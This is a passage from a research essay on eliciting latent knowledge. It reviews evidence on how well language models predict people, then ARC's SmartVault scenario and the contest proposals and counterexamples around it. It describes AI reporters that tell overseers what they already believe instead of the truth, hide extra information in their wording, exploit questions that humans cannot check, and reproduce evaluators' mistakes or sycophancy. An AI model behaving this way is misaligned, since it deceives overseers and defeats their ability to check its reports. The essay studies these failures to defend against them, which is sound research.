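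Some of this comes from ordinary inference. A participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, so the model can answer a question about supervisors that the interview never raised. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten scored questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Much of the interview was also unnecessary, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

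The predictions were much worse for the economic games. On a scale of 0 to 1, the fully informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Giving Claude more information about a person did not improve its predictions. Its simulated players stayed closer than real players to the choice that earns the most money, a tendency Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality.

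Simulated people also resemble each other too much. With demographics alone, their answers varied only 70% as much as real answers, measured by standard deviation. For the fully informed simulations, which were given interviews and surveys, the figure was 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also matched their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 in real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the fully informed ones. In the five experiments, the fully informed simulations ranked the effects well (r = 0.92, though on only five studies) but typically made them about five times too large.

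A larger test of "digital twins", language models given a person's past answers and asked to respond as that person, had more discouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought back 1,784 people who had each answered more than 500 questions for a public data set. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on these people and put the same questions to their twins. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

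By this measure the twins scored 0.748. The same language model scored 0.746 with only demographics and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The several hundred extra answers therefore barely improved the score. They helped more with telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and humans was 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics only, but both are weak. The twins' estimates of group averages were not very accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the typical twin-based estimate of a group's mean was about as accurate as asking ten people.

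The twins look much worse than the interview-based simulations partly because the studies score predictions differently. Peng and colleagues compute a correlation across people for each question, while the earlier version of Park's study computed one across questions for each person, which makes a high score much easier to get. Most people like holidays more than taxes, and a model that predicts only this will correlate well with almost anyone's answers. Park and colleagues also used the General Social Survey, which asks about familiar subjects in a familiar format, while Peng and colleagues used many new stimuli. The newer version of Park's study also uses a newer model. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks on their own data, Claude with only demographics still agreed with a generic simulated person more often (75%) than with the actual person (61%). With the interview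 and survey answers, it agreed with the actual person more often (73%) than with the generic one (64%). Better information and better models evidently help predict individuals, at least on familiar questions.

### Centaur and the problem of new situations

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

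Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants they had kept out of the training data. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which means it gave the choices people made a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%. The figure was 56% for unmodified Llama and 57% for specialised cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

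Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks less similar to its training data. Centaur was trained on an experiment about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted well when the same experiment was about magic carpets (60%, against 53% for Llama). It also handled a gambling task with three options, although the closest training tasks had two. In logical reasoning, which was entirely absent from the training data, the typical probability was only 19%, but this was still higher than Llama's 15%.

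Critics doubt that this amounts to a model of how people think. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them from start to finish. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds their odds swap. Predicting that a player will repeat their last choice works well in almost every round, but a player who followed that rule would never switch machines. Centaur predicted the next choice in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all.

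(The "participants" in that comparison were simulated with a standard learning model, so it doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.) Comparisons with human data are more mixed. In a gambling task that measures how people explore, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at different statistics for the same task and found that Centaur did not change its behaviour as people do when they have more rounds left. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made far more errors than people. Critics quoted by Science (2025) complained that in other respects it is too good, because it can recall more digits than people can and gives superhumanly fast reaction times.

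Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. On the four tasks where Centaur had done best, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the real choices better than the specialised models did. When they deleted everything except the record of past choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

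The order to answer "J" is a less telling test than it looks, because the rest of the transcript showed people who plainly weren't following that order, and a good predictor would expect them to keep ignoring it. The result with only the choices left is harder to dismiss. Still, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions in every case, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that the criticism doesn't explain Centaur's success on unseen participants and experiments. Centaur has most likely learned real regularities of human behaviour and also relies heavily on the person's own recent choices. A human simulator in the SmartVault would not have that help, because it would have to predict what a person would conclude from a new video without any earlier answers about that video.

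### Beliefs that differ from the truth

None of the tests so far separates what people believe from what is true. Psychologists have a standard way to do that. In the classic story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Psychologists then ask where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Anyone who answers "green" is giving its actual location, not Maxi's belief. Children start to get this right between about four and six.

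GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds in a 2024 study by Kosinski. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories for the study, to make sure that the model had not memorised the answers. But small changes to a story could still make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, describes one of Ullman's tests from 2023. Someone finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label, and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed this version. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. The model failed to recognise that this changed her belief, apparently because it had learned how this kind of story usually goes.

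Later models do better, though not uniformly. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested OpenAI models over 1,350 trials, asking them to estimate the chance that a character would look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container where the character believed the object to be and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o was erratic, and its averages for the right answer ranged from 43% to 77%. People who know where the object is overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the "curse of knowledge". GPT-5 did not show this bias, so it predicted the character correctly but did not match the human judgments recorded in the original study.

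Models' scores varied much more on a harder set of false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which studies getting others to believe things through actions instead of talk. The published gaps and variances imply scores of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku got nothing right. *OmniToM* (2026) requires models to set out the characters' beliefs explicitly. GPT-5 scored from 74 to 90 out of 100 on identifying where a belief came from, depending on the type of story.

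All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do at the end of 2026. Still, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, reports that even frontier models match people on many of these tests but can fail when the format changes slightly. It adds that a model may correctly state what someone believes and then not act accordingly. That failure to act matters less for a reporter, which only has to state things.

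### Following what a user knows and wants

A person's beliefs can change with every message in a conversation, whereas in most of these stories a belief changes at most once. Developers of AI assistants now build simulated users meant to reproduce these changes. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents a user's knowledge as a graph of concepts, with arrows from each concept to those that build on it. The user may be unaware of a concept, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or fully familiar with it. After each message, a language model judges which concepts the assistant explained well, and fixed rules update the graph. For instance, the simulated user cannot master a concept without its prerequisites, and learns less when given too much at once.

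Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants. Where people at a given level of knowledge clearly preferred or learned more from one assistant, the simulator favoured the same one 73 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also did better than three simulators that did not update a knowledge state. This is evidence that tracking knowledge improves predictions, but the predictions are about group averages, and the tracking happens in a graph outside the language model. The comparison doesn't show whether a language model tracks a person's knowledge on its own.

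Satisfaction is harder to observe, since a dissatisfied user often just rephrases the request. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained models on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to write a private verdict on the assistant, with a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. The largest model's ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.45. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated those reference ratings from the conversations, so in this test the trained models were agreeing with another AI's guess about the users. (Naous and colleagues also report improved agreement with ratings by real users.)

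The comparison of writing styles is more direct, because the real users' messages are available. Gemini is very capable in general, but it scored 0.64 when told to act like a user, on an index where 1 means that simulated messages match human ones in features such as vocabulary and syntax. A trained model with 12 billion parameters, far smaller than Gemini, scored 0.86.

### Reading a character's belief inside the network

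A model's answers alone don't show whether it represents what someone believes or produces the right words in some other way. Researchers therefore look at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers. If a simple probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

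Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. They trained separate probes for every attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another.

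The probe could read the truth from many attention heads. It could not read Noor's belief from most of them, but it identified that belief correctly more than 80% of the time using a small group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both. The model therefore represented Noor's belief separately from the facts, even though it answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

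A probe may read information that the model doesn't use in its answers, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was working. Shifting them in the direction that the probes associated with false statements that the character believes doubled the score on false-belief questions to 66%. A shift in a random direction had no effect, and, more surprisingly, neither did a shift in the direction for the character's belief alone. The successful shift also lowered the score from 95% to 85% on stories where the character was right, so part of the improvement may have come from making the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similarly readable beliefs in a model that processes video, which is closer to the SmartVault's predictor.

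### How a model looks up who saw what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) went further and worked out how a model produces the answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

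Prakash and colleagues hypothesize that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in the order they appear. When it reads "coffee", it stores with that word the information that this is the second drink and that it goes with the second character and the second container. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model looks for the drink with matching numbers and retrieves the label "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve "coffee". They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

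To test the last step, they swapped activations between two stories:

1. They ran the model on the story above, where the right answer is "coffee", the second drink.
2. They ran it on another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second and fills the bottle with something else. To the same question, the right answer is now "tea", the first drink.
3. They ran the first story again, but at the last position before the answer they replaced the activations in one layer with those from the second story. They repeated this for each layer.

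If the model had already fetched the word by that layer, the swap should carry "tea" into the first story. If it had only identified which drink to fetch, the swap should carry over the label "first drink". The first drink in the first story is beer, so the model should then answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

Both things happened. Swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 test cases, and swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer". The "beer" answers are hard to explain unless the model held a label pointing to a position in the story. Changing that label changed the answer, so the model was also using it.

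Prakash and colleagues used other swaps to trace the earlier steps, including what happens when one character can watch another. If Bob cannot see Carla, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story says he can see her, the right answer is "coffee". When they copied in the activations for the sentence about visibility from a story in which the observer could see, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The model apparently attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses the label to add what the observed character knows to what the observer knows.

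The experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly, and in the basic stories a character who missed something is ignorant of it but doesn't hold a false belief. But Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models and in the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do have false beliefs. Much of the mechanism isn't specific to minds. A model needs to keep track of which things go together to read almost any text, and here it seems to use the same method to keep track of who knows what.

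It is much less clear how a model represents the person it is talking to. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that used GPT-3's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent text) of the names of hundreds of famous people to predict how the public sees their personalities. It also describes a study in which language models inferred users' personality traits from ordinary chats. So models contain information about people's traits and can estimate a user's traits when asked. Neither result shows that a model routinely forms such estimates, or that they affect its answers the way the labels in Prakash's stories do.

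### How accurate is accurate enough?

The argument about eliciting latent knowledge requires a human model accurate enough to reproduce people's wrong answers as well as their right ones, but the model does not have to capture everyone's quirks. The SmartVault's owners would probably train a reporter on labels from many people, or from people who had discussed each case carefully, so the model has to predict what a typical careful labeller would say. Most of what digital twins miss is how one person differs from another, so their poor results damage the argument less than they first seem to.

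It is unfair to judge the models' 73% accuracy against the data set Christiano and colleagues imagine, which has a billion examples and no errors. Labels for simple cases would be far more consistent than survey answers, because people change their minds about politics and religion within two weeks, but not about whether a diamond is in plain view.

Predicting people accurately matters most in cases that fool them, and how well models do there depends on why people are fooled. When the cause is bad reasoning, current models are likely to mispredict what people will think. Simulated people are too rational in games and too consistent in their opinions, and GPT-5 doesn't share people's difficulty ignoring what they know. A human simulator with these faults would sometimes predict suspicions that the owners would not have.

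But the owners of the SmartVault are mostly fooled because they lack information. They see a diamond on the screen and don't know that the picture is false. False-belief tests measure the ability to work out what someone believes when they have missed something, and GPT-5 already does better on some of them than the people who took them. In those tests, though, the AI is told outright who saw what. In the vault, it would have to work out for itself, from a video and a list of actions, that no person would notice the tampering, and none of these experiments tests whether it could.

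## Does an accurate model of people make honest answers harder to obtain?

Suppose an AI could work out that nobody watching the vault would notice the tampering. It would then know both what had happened to the diamond and what the owners would get wrong about it, so it could warn them. It could also use that knowledge to tell them what they already believed.

Suppose a guard sees repeated access to one location in memory and thinks nothing of it. An AI that predicts her reaction probably understands what she means by "tampering", and it can work out which fact she is missing. A good model of people therefore makes the AI less likely to misread a question and better able to point out a mistake. But a reporter that repeats the guard's mistake needs the same prediction. Whether the owners get a reporter that points out her mistake or one that repeats it depends on the training, and the labels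 for that training come from people like the guard.

### When the predictor already models people

Because the reporter shares the predictor's network, it may not have to learn about people. If the predictor already forecasts what people will say, the reporter can get a perfect training score by passing the question to that part of the network and copying the result. This would require few new weights. A direct translator has more to learn, because it needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to "diamond", "room" and everything else people ask about. Christiano and colleagues think it is almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse parts of the predictor if the two train together.

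Cutting the reporter off from the part of the predictor that models people would not be enough to get honest answers, which is why Christiano and colleagues set weight sharing aside. The reporter could still learn from the labels to simulate people, and this could be simpler than learning to translate, so a method that prevented it would have to exploit something other than simplicity. Such a method would probably also work on a reporter that borrows the predictor's human model, since the two reporters behave alike in most other respects, so the self-taught simulator is the harder case.

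This order of work makes sense for anyone who wants a method that cannot fail. But a developer working with one particular language model has a model that already learned a great deal about people from its training text. In that case a borrowed simulator is probably the more likely failure, so a method that only blocked borrowing might be useful even though it would guarantee nothing.

### Why mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator

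Systematic labelling errors do more damage than random ones. If a labeller presses the wrong button at random once in a thousand videos, no reporter can predict when it will happen, so the human simulator gains no advantage. But if labellers always miss tampering when the room is dark, the simulator can learn to make the same mistake. More data makes this worse, because it gives the simulator more examples of the pattern.

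Some writers see this as the main obstacle to honest reporting. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects trouble with sufficiently powerful AI because the best predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who produced them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest several remedies.

The simplest remedy is to generate an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and penalize the reporter only if people are confident that its answer is clearly the worse of the two. The reporter then doesn't have to match people's answers exactly, so a translator isn't penalized for unusual wording. This is harder to apply to probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, it isn't obvious that a 10% forecast of its staying was clearly worse than a 90% one. One way around this is to have the predictor sample a single definite scenario and ask the reporter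 what happens in it.

Another remedy is an AI critic that points out how a labeller might have gone wrong. The critic relies directly on a good model of people. People can discard every label the critic makes them doubt, as long as enough cases remain in which they are almost certain.

A reporter that learns from less data also gives labellers fewer chances to make mistakes. If it needs only 10,000 examples, the labellers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But an obvious way for the reporter to learn from fewer examples is to share the predictor's weights, which may make training more likely to produce the human simulator.

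Finally, developers could look for harmful labels using influence functions, which are statistical tools that estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. If a few wrong labels cause the reporter to simulate people, those labels should have an unusually large influence on cases where the two reporters would disagree. People can then recheck or remove them.

This last remedy works best if training would favour the direct translator on perfect data. That would leave a margin of error, and the wrong labels would stand out because nothing else would count against the direct translator. ARC therefore first looked for a way to make training favour it.

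### Five penalties and their counterexamples

The general method is to add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = errors on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters have equal error, so training should favor the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties and, for each, find a case in which it fails.

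Penalising complicated reporters might favour a translator over a human simulator, because a translator only needs definitions of people's concepts, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a group of five live cells that drifts diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, whereas a simulator only has to store how the objects behave. If each object had a million cells, the translator's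 definitions would be far longer, but the simulator could still use a short rule such as "it drifts diagonally".

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to do inference in a person's entire Bayes net to answer even one question, but the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Size is again a problem, though. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, even a quick look at many of them takes a long time, while the time needed to simulate a person stays the same. Harder inference problems would slow the simulator but may not help the translator. An encrypted message that the simulator cannot decipher would probably defeat the predictor too, so the translator would have no answer to look up. ARC considers this counterexample much less decisive than the one against penalising complexity, and does not rule out that a clever choice of training questions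 would give the translator a lasting advantage.

The next idea is to penalise a reporter for the total computation behind the activations it reads. This is meant to penalise the simulator more than the translator, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor works out last. If a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips on camera, the translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens, but the simulator can't do so until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip.

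This penalty fails when what people will believe becomes clear before what is true. For example, a careful robber might tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that the owners will think so. The better it predicts people, the sooner it can stop, so an accurate human model directly defeats the penalty.

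A fourth penalty increases with the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. A translator suits only one predictor. To find the diamond, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so it would receive a larger penalty.

A human simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when used with any other. The description might be short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few laws of physics cover a vast number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if detailed models of people make the predictor's description longer, this doesn't help penalize the human simulator, because both reporters already specify how people answer questions. Knowing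 either reporter would shorten the description of that part of the predictor by the same amount.

The remaining penalty is for inconsistency across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that reports tampering only where it is visible looks suspicious, and so does one that produces the strange correlation in the 49% example. A simulator could adjust its answers to pass such checks, but it would need information about where people's expectations go wrong, and extracting it from the full predictor might take more work than translating honestly.

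ARC responds that a rough model could be good enough. If a person's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the person's errors. The reporter could run that model thousands of times with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight".

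These counterexamples show that a penalty could fail with some possible predictor, but they don't show that it would fail with any existing network. Most require a predictor far larger or stranger than a person's model of the world. ARC expects that a best practical attempt would use many of these ideas. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method that works in the worst case exists.

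ARC had more hope for combinations. One idea is to shorten the translator by leaving out most of its definitions. The reporter would store only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and then search the predictor for something that fits these facts and everything else people believe about diamonds. But "whatever a person would call a diamond after watching the video" fits them too. The search would need another rule to exclude it, which is the original problem again, although the system could now learn the rule.

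### Contest entries that target the human model

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. Each prize-winning proposal got past all the counterexamples ARC had published by then, but ARC had a new counterexample for each main family of winners.

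Several entrants wanted to keep the reporter from having a model of minds. In one version, an auxiliary model tries to use the reporter's activations to predict how people behave, and the reporter is penalized if the auxiliary model succeeds. The test must involve something other than the training questions, or it would penalize good answers too. For instance, the auxiliary model could predict what people say when they are unsure, or how confident they will be.

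The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. It gives the same answers as the original, but its inner workings are hard to adapt to any other task. Cryptographers think it is plausible to scramble a program so thoroughly that it is useful only for running, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals. If the scrambled simulator is still simpler than a translator, training with the penalty would only produce a reporter with a scrambled human model, which developers would find harder to detect.

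Another group proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should contain enough to answer people's questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video from which a person would draw conclusions. The proposal won a prize, but the best compression might be to work out what a person would conclude and store only that. This would discard everything that means nothing to people, including evidence that they are wrong. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a network could compute such a compression. It expects the best compressor in practice would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

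*ELK Proposal* takes the opposite approach and makes the predictor depend on a human model. The predictor has to do part of its thinking through a simulated copy of the person who labels the data, and training cannot change this copy:

1. The predictor thinks for some time about the video and the actions.
2. An encoder turns its conclusions into beliefs for the simulated person.
3. The simulated person thinks about them for a while.
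4. A decoder turns the result back into the predictor's own terms, and the predictor finishes its forecast.
5. The encoder translates the predictor's final conclusions into beliefs for the simulated person, and a simple reporter reads off the answer.

The hope is that the simulated person will be most useful to the predictor when the encoder tells them the truth. But an encoder might be honest in step 2, when it needs help, and dishonest in step 5. To prevent this, the handover times vary at random during training, so the encoder cannot tell which step it is in.

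Hubinger found a way to defeat this design. The encoder could work out what extra cameras around the vault *would* show, and give the simulated person these imaginary videos. On the training examples, the videos are accurate and help with the forecast. But a clever enough plan could fool the extra cameras too, and then the simulated person would believe the diamond was safe while the predictor represented it as gone. *ELK Proposal* accepts this as a definite counterexample and estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has one.

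The Alignment Research Center gives a stranger counterexample to similar entries. If the predictor needs the answer to some calculation, it could tell the simulated person about an imaginary world in which a computer in the corner is running that calculation and everything depends on the output. The person would do useful work while holding beliefs unrelated to the vault.

Other entries relied on the extra information in honest answers. In the most popular family, a second AI uses the reporter's answers for another task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The human simulator's answers depend only on the actions and the predicted video, so they should be less useful than the translator's. But a reporter could hide extra information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Entrants found ways to limit this, and the Alignment Research Center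 then had to assume that people would never be able to check some questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. To exploit such questions without being caught, a reporter needs to know what people can check, so an accurate model of people again helps it to cheat.

Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a series of thefts, suppose the thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it appears between two camera frames. The translator's account changes little from one theft to the next, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The predictor's own states may not change smoothly, though. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

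Three other winning entries would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that a reporter that starts honest needs only small updates to stay honest. Many machine learning researchers find something like this plausible. The approach could fail if a predictor develops a new way of modelling the world alongside the old one, because an honest reporter would then need a whole new set of definitions at once. Adding a human simulator for the new part might then be simpler.

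### What the 2026 theorems establish

The contest produced arguments about imaginary networks. Friedl and colleagues set out to prove something more general, which required an exact definition of honesty. They distinguish the true causal model of the environment from the agent's own model of it. Let Y be the variable in question and o what the agent observes, and let Pr_A be probability according to the agent's model. An answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if, for every other possible value y′,

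Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o)

An honest agent gives its best guess. If a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes make an honest but wrong call.

This definition is weaker than ARC wanted. If the predictor assigns tampering a 49% probability, the honest answer under this definition to "will the vault tamper with the camera?" is "no", although the owners would much prefer to be told the probability.

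The positive result is that, for sufficiently capable agents, rewarding truth can amount to rewarding honesty. It holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions:

- The agent makes a single decision and has a single utility function.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities of events in the environment.
- The agent's answer doesn't influence anything that its score depends on, apart from the score itself.
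- What the agent observes is enough to settle the value of Y with certainty.

There is then some level of capability above which the agent's best guess is always right, so honest and truthful answers are the same. The proof uses an earlier theorem that an agent must have a nearly accurate model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible under every change in circumstances. Once the model is accurate enough, it assigns the true value of Y a probability above one half, so that value is the agent's best guess.

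The last condition is demanding. A predictor that puts tampering at 49% before the video comes in cannot know the answer at that point. The result also helps only where someone can check the truth, which the owners can't do.

The impossibility theorem deals with a fallible evaluator, and it also has four conditions:

1. Training rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
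2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the circumstances that occur in training.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some circumstances outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that it may produce any of them, for all the developers know.

Under these conditions, training *may* produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than answering honestly. The proof is that rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour throughout training, so a strategy that is indifferent between the two may produce an agent that aims only at agreement.

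The theorem depends most on the fourth condition. Gradient descent can favour one network over another even when they behave identically in training. If developers knew that it favoured honest networks, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. All of ARC's penalties are attempts to break this condition.

The evaluator is part of the environment, so an agent that performs optimally in all circumstances has to learn how the evaluator judges, and an accurate human model doesn't need to be assumed separately. Such an agent can always simulate the evaluator. Real systems are less capable, so whether they can do this depends on how well they predict their evaluators.

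### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether one can still recover the truth from a model that has learned to reproduce someone's mistakes. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 234 + 123 = 457. Combining eight small language models with 12 sets of questions gave 96 "quirky" models.

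They then trained simple linear probes on the models' activations for Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. As with ARC's reporter, the training data was ambiguous. The truth and the model's output are the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn to read either, but they differ on Bob's.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe on how well it separated true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the scores of probes that followed Bob's answers and probes that followed Alice's.

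A harder test used probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. Following Bob scored 0.53 and following Alice scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from Bob's score to Alice's.

The failures matter as much for anyone who wants to rely on a probe. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so the choice of layer was important. On a set of science questions, the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. Two methods that need hardly any labels did reasonably well when they learned from easy questions, at 54% each, but fell to 15% and 36% when they learned from all the questions. (On two of the 12 sets, the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little gap to recover.)

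Mallen and colleagues also tried looking for unusual probe outputs without determining which answers were true. They recorded the usual pattern of outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced a different pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's errors. An owner who got such a warning would know not to trust the usual answer, but still wouldn't know where the diamond was.

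The experiment shows that a network can predict a mistaken person accurately and still represent the truth in a readable form, but it only tests the weight-sharing case. A linear probe is too simple to simulate Bob on its own, so it can only pick out something the network has already computed, whereas ARC's main counterexample requires a reporter large enough to learn how people reason. Bob's mistakes were also very simple, and the models had probably learned many of the right answers before being trained to give Bob's.

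### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using what a model knows about its evaluators. Each training example comes with a description of whoever judged it. After training, the developers give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how the choice of evaluator affects which answers count as good.

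One of the two experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) had to judge whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, disagreeing earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily an imaginary evaluator was swayed. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the prompt described its value. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed.

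| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to follow the descriptions closely, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The task was also easier than it may sound, because honesty earned more points whenever *s* was below 1, which is half of the training range. The model had already seen that some evaluators prefer the truth and only had to extend that pattern.

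In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for "unbiased" articles. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same request, so the labels prevented only part of the harm from the slanted articles.

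The Alignment Research Center's objection to some 2022 contest entries with a similar plan also applies here. Suppose someone trains a model to predict a series of more and more careful overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), and then asks it for the judgment of a far better one. If the training judgments aren't labeled by overseer, the model may learn to imitate an overseer slightly better than H(N) who still misses some kinds of tampering. If they are labeled, the model learns how judgments depend on the overseer's number, but it may behave unexpectedly when given a number that could never have occurred in the data.

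The addition experiment is some evidence against the last worry, since most runs handled a description that never occurred in training. But most people know how a strict marker would treat 3 + 4 = 8, and a language model has read about many strict markers. The vault's owners would have to describe an evaluator who recognises tampering that no human understands, and the model has never seen such an evaluator's judgments.

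## Why picture an AI's reasoning as a Bayes net, and does the argument depend on it?

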